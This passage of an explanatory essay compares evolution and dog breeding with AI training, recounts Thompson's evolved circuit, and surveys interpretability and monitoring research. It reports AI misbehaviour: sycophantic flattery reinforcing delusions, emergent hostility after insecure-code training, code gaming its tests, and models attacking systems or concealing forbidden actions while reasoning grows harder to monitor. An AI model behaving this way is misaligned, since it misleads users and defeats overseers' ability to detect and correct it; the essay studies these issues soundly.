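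Pope explains humanity's sudden rise in a similar way. When most animals die, what they have learned is lost. Humans passed some of their knowledge on through culture, and even if only one part in 10,000 survived, knowledge would have accumulated about 100,000 times faster than genes could change. For a machine to make the same jump for the same reason, its developer would have to create an inner learner with no regard for human values, give it billions of times as much computation as the training process around it, and leave it unsupervised. He thinks no sane developer would do this.

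### The defenders' answers

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* rejects the claim that evolution provides no evidence. If human abilities had grown steadily over millions of years, and people consciously tried to leave as many descendants as possible, we would surely have a lower estimate of the danger from AI. The opposite outcome must therefore raise that estimate, at least slightly.

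This point is correct, but how much the estimate should rise depends on how similar the two processes are, which Pope disputes.

The response also argues that Pope's distinction is not reassuring. If what people want depends on the details of what each brain learns from, the same may be true of machines, and companies keep training new models on new data with new methods. An inner learner could also cause trouble without a billionfold advantage, because it would only need to be better than the process that is supposed to control it.

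Pope's comparison may also fit future systems less well. The hyperagents described earlier already keep notes and improved tools from one round to the next. If future models learn a lot while in use, more of their behavior will depend on a process that training shaped only indirectly, as genes shape people.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent adjusts a network directly and conclude that this makes matters worse. Early humans benefited from seeming trustworthy. A small genome could not hold a complete guide to lying, so they think selection arrived at a simpler solution, which was to make many people care about honesty. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of patterns of conversation, so it may produce a model that sounds honest without caring about honesty. They add that a model can learn to predict what drunk people say without becoming drunk, and to imitate friendly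 people without becoming friendly.

Their explanation of human honesty is speculative, and they acknowledge that biologists have no complete theory of how such traits evolved. Large capacity could also have the opposite effect, since a network that can store many patterns of deception can also store a detailed understanding of what people want.

### Breeding as an alternative comparison

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, discusses that possibility. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and what surroundings they live in, much as AI developers choose a model's training text and the behavior they reward. People bred dogs from wolves to live among humans, and most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked.

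According to the essay, training has two advantages over breeding. Gradient descent does not have to wait for a useful mutation, as a breeder does. A language model can also describe in detail what people want from an ideal companion, while a dog's genes contain nothing like that concept.

The essay acknowledges that a model can understand a goal without having it, so developers have to connect the concept to what the model does. It points to models that recognize when a distressed user expresses an irrational belief and gently guide the user back to reality. It also admits that even dogs are an uncertain model for a superintelligence, because a superintelligent dog might prefer a world of perfect, tireless owners to one with actual human beings.

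*The Selfish Machine* considers the argument that because natural selection is ruthlessly competitive, intelligent aliens might well share human selfishness and hunger for power, and perhaps AI would too. Dog breeding suggests that the result depends on which traits are selected, since breeders who favor docile animals get docile animals. If companies compete by building systems that gain money and influence, as Hendrycks fears, selection could favor traits quite different from docility.

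Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the breeding essay that training a model to maximize reward does not make maximizing reward the model's goal. The essay holds that training instead produces behavior that suits the situations the model trained on. The two sides disagree about whether the result of training is close to what people want, and whether it will stay close in a system much more capable than today's.

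### What current models add

Both sides now cite the behavior of language models, and their clearest shared example is flattery. Some models have praised and agreed with users so readily that they reinforced delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to a basic urge to flatter, comparable to the squirrel's urge to hoard. The breeding essay attributes it to the training objective, because companies were also training the models to be enjoyable to talk to.

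If raters rewarded flattery, the model learned what its makers selected for, and the case is more like a program exploiting its evaluator than like the human taste for sugar. Flattery would be stronger evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument if a model used it where it had never earned a reward, or where it had lost the model one.

*Emergent misalignment* is harder to explain as a badly chosen reward. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, although nobody had rewarded hostility. The breeding essay concedes that people do not usually change their whole character in response to a few recent rewards, so nobody would have predicted this result from dogs or human learning.

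The same research has produced a partial remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, the developer tells the model that the user wants the bad behavior in this case, and the model is then less likely to behave badly elsewhere. This supports the view that developers can find and correct such problems by experiment, as long as a faulty model does little harm before anyone notices.

In 2023 Pope listed eight methods for making models behave as intended and eleven advances in ability, and he expected no catastrophic conflict between any of the methods and any of the advances. The response to Pope counts this as weak evidence, because the worry concerns systems far more capable than the ones people had tested. Models have since become much more capable, and developers have had to keep adding new methods. We cannot tell from evolution whether those methods will keep pace with models'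 abilities, because no breeder has worked with an animal more intelligent than the breeder.

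## Why evolved systems are hard to understand, and how far they can be understood

People bred docile dogs long before anyone knew what a gene was. Selection requires only that someone can recognize a good result, so people can use it to make things they could not have designed and may not understand.

The argument that evolved systems will be hard to understand runs as follows:

1. Selection keeps the candidates that score well, and being easy to understand normally adds nothing to a score.
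2. A candidate can therefore rely on any effect that raises its score, including effects that its designer did not know about or meant to exclude.
3. Each version is an altered copy of an earlier one, so the final design carries traces of its history, whether or not they still do anything.
4. The process can produce results faster than people can study them.
5. Therefore, evolved systems will tend to be hard to understand, and understanding may come too late to be useful.

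In 1950, Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, especially late in its education. But he thought the teacher might still be able to predict the machine's behavior to some extent.

The fourth premise comes from the paper that began Wiener's dispute with Samuel. Wiener compared the operators of a fast machine to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have sound muscles but cannot stand because they get no information about the position of their limbs. An operator may likewise have a working off switch but not know that it is time to use it.

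Reading all 30,000 programs tested in a search, at ten minutes each, would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. But usually only the winner needs study before anyone uses it, so the difficulty Wiener described arises mainly when the machine is already acting or has already produced its successor.

### How engineers keep designs understandable

Engineers' designs are easier to follow than evolved ones because engineers have to be able to follow a design to produce it. Adrian Thompson pointed out in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) that a person who wanted to use every physical interaction in a circuit would need equations for every piece of metal and silicon in it, and would have to consider all of them at every stage of the design. Because this is impractical, engineers divide a system into parts they can understand separately, restrict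 how the parts affect each other, and repeat this at larger scales.

These restrictions reduce how much a person has to keep in mind. A circuit of 100 components has 4,950 pairs that might interact. If an engineer groups the components into ten modules of ten and allows one connection between each pair of modules, there are 450 pairs inside the modules and 45 connections between them, or 495 in all. A search that only measures performance does not need these restrictions, and they may exclude the best designs.

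Anatomy has familiar examples of the traces of history in the third premise. In mammals, a nerve that controls the larynx runs from the brain down into the chest, passes under a large artery near the heart and returns to the throat. In a giraffe the detour is several meters long. The route was direct in fishlike ancestors and lengthened gradually as necks did. Nobody could work out the reason for this route from the nerve's function alone. Evolved programs also contain leftovers, such as useless branches that enlarge program trees.

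### Thompson's circuit

Thompson, of the University of Sussex, wanted to see what evolution would produce on a real chip if nobody imposed an engineer's restrictions. The chip had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections depend on bits stored in its memory. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the 64-by-64 grid, which a string of 1,800 bits fully described. He supplied no clock and no outside components, and many people told him the task could not be done. Without them it was hard, because each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts 200,000 times as long.

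The procedure was an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, except that the computer loaded every candidate onto the chip and measured it there instead of simulating it:

1. The computer generated 50 random strings.
2. It loaded each string and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order.
3. The score was, in essence, the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones.
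4. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. Crossover and mutation of the better strings produced the other 49, with an average of 2.7 mutations each.

Thompson also had to revise the score. Experiments with an earlier version failed because it checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, which gave too little credit for small improvements. He also calibrated the score so that a circuit connecting the input directly to the output scored zero. Without this calibration, small measurement effects caused the search to get stuck on these useless circuits.

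No circuit in the first generation could do the task at all. The best one scored slightly above zero because of noise.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| First | A constant 5 volts |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for the low tone, a copy of the input for the high tone |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for the low tone and mostly low for the high tone, with very irregular waves |
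| 2,800 | Low for the low tone, high with rapid glitches for the high tone |
| 3,500 | Correct except for rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct, with no spikes |

Sometime before generation 2,800, the circuit's two responses swapped, which the score allowed. Thompson wrote that the intermediate waveforms would look absurd to a digital designer. The manufacturer intended the cells to switch between two states, but they are groups of transistors that can also produce voltages in between, and evolution used those voltages. The run continued to generation 5,000 and took two to three weeks, most of it spent playing tones.

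Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. About half had no path through the wiring to the output. He tested the cells with a program that picked them at random, including those with no such path, and froze their outputs one at a time. The program left a cell frozen if performance did not suffer, and Thompson watched an oscilloscope for spikes that it missed. In the end, 32 cells remained unfrozen.

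A few of these cells had no path to the circuit's output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson froze them. One of them had an output that wasn't connected to anything, and freezing it severely damaged performance. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit also depended on the temperature and on the piece of silicon it ran on. It worked perfectly across the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but the output for the high tone began to flicker at 43.0°C, and the output for the low tone began to flicker at 23.5°C. When Thompson moved the design to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. It also performed worse on another chip of the same type.

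Another member of the final population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score in the new corner, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The common retelling, in which the circuit worked on only one chip, therefore exaggerates the problem. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would score badly.

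### What later analysis explained

For some time after the experiment, people could only speculate about how the circuit worked. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell then studied it with methods from both neuroscience and electronics. They froze and replaced parts, changed the input, watched the power consumption and measured internal signals, although connecting a probe sometimes stopped the circuit from working.

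They found that the circuit measures the length of a single pulse, so it does not need a continuous tone. A pulse is the high half of a wave and lasts 50 microseconds for the high tone and 500 for the low one. The output takes the correct value within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending.

This was hard to believe, because the circuit appeared to do nothing during the pulse. According to the logic diagram, a high input would break most of the feedback loops, and the circuit would settle into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds. Power consumption dropped to its resting level, and the internal signals that Thompson and Layzell could measure stayed constant. They also built a small detector on the chip to catch internal pulses too short to see from outside, and it caught none. Yet when the input fell, the circuit responded according to how long the pulse had been.

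Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behavior, so it must have depended on some physical property of the original chip that the logic diagram left out.

Thompson and Layzell traced the circuit's ancestry back to the first circuit that had responded to pulse length at all. After each pulse, it oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate parent always oscillated at the lower frequency. Parent and child had identical logic diagrams, which was further evidence that the effect did not come from the logic.

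Thompson and Layzell could then explain most of the final circuit. One part starts to oscillate when the pulse ends, and the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation differ slightly between long and short pulses. Two other parts turn the difference into a steady output and hold it. This works only if signals between the parts arrive after exactly the right delays. The mysterious unconnected cells all lie on or next to the paths of these signals. When Thompson and Layzell varied the delays in a simulation, the effects resembled those of interfering with the cells.

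The researchers could not work out how the chip stores the length of the pulse. They suspected that some small unintended capacitance slowly charged or discharged, and they ruled out heating and several other causes.

Thompson and Layzell did not know how the timing works, but they could still answer the question that matters most to an engineer, which is whether the circuit would stay reliable. The tests during evolution lasted only seconds, so the circuit might have contained a fault that appeared after hours. But every pulse forces the whole circuit back into the same fixed logic state, which makes such long-term faults very unlikely.

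Other evolved circuits have also been hard to understand. Layzell and Jon Bird later tried to evolve oscillators, and one of their circuits turned out to be a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Some of the others were real oscillators, but according to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Bird and Layzell found it "difficult to clarify exactly how these circuits" worked.

These cases support the second premise well but the general conclusion less well, because Thompson chose the conditions most likely to produce a strange circuit. He allowed any connection, used no clock and tested on a single physical chip. An evolved program that runs on an ordinary computer cannot exploit stray capacitance, because the hardware shields it from such effects.

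### What mathematics rules out

Some people argue that theorems about computation make complex programs impossible to understand. They usually have in mind a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of a program's behavior, such as whether it sorts every list correctly, not its code. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have the property or none do.

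To prove this, suppose a checker could determine whether any given program sorts correctly. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then sorts its list. The new program sorts correctly if P eventually stops, but never starts sorting if P runs forever. The checker would therefore determine whether P stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do for every program.

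Rice's theorem does not imply that any particular program is beyond understanding. Programmers often prove that a particular sorting program is correct. The theorem applies equally to human-written and evolved programs, so it can't explain why evolved programs would be harder to understand. It also assumes unlimited memory. With limited memory, an algorithm could in principle check every state, though even 100 bits have more than 10^30 states.

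Designers can also avoid the problem by keeping only changes that come with a proof, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. The search would lose some correct programs, but every program it kept would certainly have the proven property. This is practical where the goal is exact, as with methods for multiplying matrices. People may still not understand why a method works, even with a proof that it does.

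A second idea is *computational irreducibility*, a term the physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced in the 1980s. A process is irreducible if running it step by step is about the fastest way to find out what state it will reach. Wolfram's standard example is Rule 30, which recolors a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell takes the opposite of its left-hand neighbor's color if the cell itself or its right-hand neighbor is black, and otherwise takes the left-hand neighbor's color.

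If the row starts with a single black cell, the color of that cell over time runs black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, with no visible pattern. Anyone can learn the rule in a minute, but Wolfram conjectured that there is no real shortcut for computing the millionth color.

Thompson's circuit, by contrast, is easy to predict. At the chip's usual temperature, the output is steady at 5 volts for any tone above about 4.5 kilohertz and at 0 volts for any tone below about 1.6 kilohertz. But its mechanism took years to work out, and part of it is still unknown. Irreducibility therefore limits prediction but has little bearing on whether people can understand how a system works.

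It also limits only some predictions. Mathematicians can calculate that a program will take about 1,070 trials on average to evolve a string of 100 ones, though nobody can predict which bits will flip. A designer who needs to know that a machine will never exceed a certain speed does not have to predict its every movement.

Irreducibility helps explain why the results of an evolutionary search surprise the people who start it. If no method predicts the outcome faster than running the search, they cannot know the result in advance, though they can still study it afterward.

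### When selection produces clear structures

The first premise is true of most fitness measures, but the results need not be tangled. Some evolved designs are familiar to any expert. Eleven designs on Koza's list infringed existing patents, so their structure matched something an engineer had already explained. Salon reported that some algorithms arrived at other inventors' patented designs, while novel results puzzled engineers.

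Clear structure can also evolve because it needs fewer connections. In 2013 Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved small neural networks to detect whether an object was present on both sides of an eight-pixel input, with four pixels on the left and four on the right. A person would probably solve this by building one detector for each side and combining their outputs.

Networks selected only for performance were tangled and never divided the work between left and right. In other runs, selection also favored networks with less wiring, as an animal with less wiring in its brain needs less material and energy. In 56 percent of those runs, the networks handled the two sides in separate modules. The networks selected for less wiring performed at least as well as the others, and they adapted faster when the task changed.

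The penalty on connections favored separate modules because they need few long connections. Modules are also easier for people to follow, though nobody had selected for clarity. Engineers similarly divide a design into parts because they cannot keep the whole of it in mind. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found that modular circuits also evolved when the task kept switching between goals that had parts in common, but usually not when the goal stayed the same.

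The result is limited evidence because the experiment's task divides naturally into two halves, unlike many tasks. A module's inner workings may also be impossible to understand, even if it connects neatly to the rest of the system. But the experiment shows that the designer's choice of what to penalize can strongly affect how tangled the evolved system is.

A 2025 comparison suggests that evolved networks can be easier to understand than trained ones. Akarsh Kumar, Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley studied networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and returns its color, and a computer repeats this for every point.

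The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set. The site then showed them mutated versions of the pictures they had chosen. Visitors could also continue from pictures that other people had bred. Over many choices they produced recognizable images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple, although the people who made the early choices were not aiming for those images.

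Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train networks of the same layout to draw the same pictures. The outputs were nearly identical, so comparing them would not have revealed how different the networks were inside. In the evolved skull network, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye while leaving the rest of the face intact. A similar change in the trained network usually distorted the picture in ways that had no simple description. The evolved network also used a single representation of the skull's symmetry for both sides, while the trained one had in effect learned each side separately.

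It is hard to tell which part of the process made the difference, because Picbreeder's networks began small and grew, people selected them by eye, and nobody set a target. Earlier work suggests that the lack of a target was important. In 2011 Brian Woolley and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm to search deliberately for pictures from Picbreeder, and the searches generally failed to reproduce them. An image that survives many rounds of changing tastes may need a structure that can vary in sensible ways, whereas a network evolved toward one fixed target only has to match it.

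The comparison refutes the claim that blind variation always produces a mess, but it does not establish that evolved networks are generally clearer than trained ones. It covers only a few tiny networks, which the researchers chose from a very large collection because they were interesting, and Thompson's circuit is a strong counterexample. Whether selection leads to clear structures depends on how much complexity lowers fitness, whether the goal stays fixed, and what the representation makes easy to change.

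### Code that people can read

Systems guided by language models, such as AlphaEvolve, avoid part of the problem because they return source code. The language model learned from programs that people wrote for other people to read, so its code usually has meaningful names, familiar structures and comments. Selection does not have to favor readable code, because the model that proposes the changes already tends to write it.

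Novikov and colleagues say they used AlphaEvolve to schedule work in Google's data centers, instead of training a neural network, partly because the resulting code is easier to interpret and debug. Readable code can also make cheating easier to detect. A programmer who read the program that scheduled one database transaction and skipped the other 99 could see what it did, but the same policy would be much harder to spot in a network's weights.

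A person can read every line of a program without understanding what it will do. Consider this complete program: take a whole number, halve it if it is even, multiply it by three and add one if it is odd, and repeat until you reach 1. Starting from 27, the process climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. The instructions are simple enough for a child to follow, yet mathematicians tried for decades and failed to prove that the process reaches 1 from every starting number.

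Evolved code is also hard to understand because a feature may have no reason behind it beyond the score. Much of the late progress in such searches comes from adjusting numbers. If a person had written a program that multiplies something by 0.37, one could ask them why. In an evolved program, 0.37 may be there only because it scored slightly better than 0.36 on the tests.

Comments may also mislead. The model writes a comment by predicting what a programmer would say about such code, and the comment may remain after later edits change what the code does. In the system that evolved programming puzzles, the comments listed impressive skills that the puzzles did not require.

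The main limitation is that people may be able to read only a small part of the result. When a system evolves the code that trains a neural network, people can read the training code, but the trained network is a long list of weights. Understanding what the network does requires methods that analyze the network itself.

### What researchers can see inside trained networks

Most of the reasons evolved systems are hard to understand also apply to trained networks, although these are not evolved in the strict sense. Gradient descent reduces error whether or not the result is easy to understand, each version of the network is an adjustment of the last, and training produces far more structure than people can study by hand.

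Neural networks are easier to examine than Thompson's circuit in one respect. A network's weights and arithmetic describe it completely, and a copy on another computer behaves almost exactly like the original. Researchers can record or change any number inside it without the disturbance that a probe causes on a chip, but networks are still hard to understand, mostly because of their scale.

*Interpretability* is the study of the insides of networks. Its natural starting point is the *neuron*, a single unit that produces one number for each fragment of text. Researchers look for text that makes a neuron respond strongly and try to say what the neuron detects.

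For years this approach seemed hopeless for many neurons. One neuron in an image network responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If so, researchers can learn little about a neuron's function from what it responds to, and must first train a second network to separate the concepts. In 2023 OpenAI researchers using an automated method could interpret only about 1.7 percent of the neurons they examined, even by their most generous measure.

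In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this picture was largely wrong. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats these two directions, or poles, separately. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that about 90 percent of the poles in one open language model have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

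According to Cammarata, many neurons look muddled because researchers do not know how they developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy". During training it came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had unrelated functions. The third premise therefore applies to trained networks too, and looking at earlier versions helps here as it helped Thompson and Layzell.

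The 90 percent figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. The figure also depends on what counts as one job. If an analyst may call "iy" and "do it yourself" a single job because one grew out of the other, few neurons will fail the test. Cammarata acknowledges that the number changes with such choices and warns against relying on it too heavily.

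The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used tests that depend less on the analyst's judgment. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in another language model. A second model, given only a neuron's description, distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy. If a neuron responds to mentions of Colorado, for example, random text will rarely contain any. In a harder test, the second model guessed how strongly the neuron would respond to each fragment of text. Using those guesses in place of the neuron's strong responses undid 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons with several unrelated functions.

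Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a compatible conclusion by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output, as well as what activates it. One neuron is active on text about two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it pushes the model toward the name "John".

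Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so people can still read the knowledge even though it is spread out.

Understanding each neuron would not amount to understanding the model, because so many of them act together. Tigges and colleagues reported that their model's error rose by only 2.9 percent when they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neurons they studied for each fragment of text. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest to 21.5 percent in the largest,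 but the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest has so many more neurons.

At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days to look through the 286,000 neurons for a single fragment of text. inneratom-ai also found that the model from the Goodfire paper keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons when the count includes a part that the original experiment left alone. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons matter, not whether each has one main job, so the reply does not contradict Cammarata's estimate. It shows that a network of clear parts may still be too large for anyone to follow without help from other programs.

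Some leading groups have stopped making complete understanding their main goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Anthropic's team had long aimed to explain the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now concentrates on safety work that can have an effect immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

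A developer may not need to know how a model represents every fact to find out whether it is planning to disobey an instruction. Thompson and Layzell similarly stopped seeking a complete explanation of the circuit and asked whether it would stay reliable.

One way to find out is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but that text is becoming a less dependable guide. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening as less of the systems' reasoning is visible. Lindsey gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

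Researchers are therefore trying to read the reasoning from the network's internal activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words at each point, including some that never appear in its output. The paper describes these concepts as a small part of the network's activity, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. So the method could reveal an unspoken plan and still leave most of the computation unexplained.

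Much of this work happens after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's team has investigated cases in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to conceal forbidden actions, looking for what the models were representing internally when they acted. This understanding comes late, as Wiener feared, but it can still help developers change the next model. Methods that inspect a model's activity while it runs could warn people in time to intervene, if they detect the dangerous cases and do not raise so many false alarms that people ignore them.
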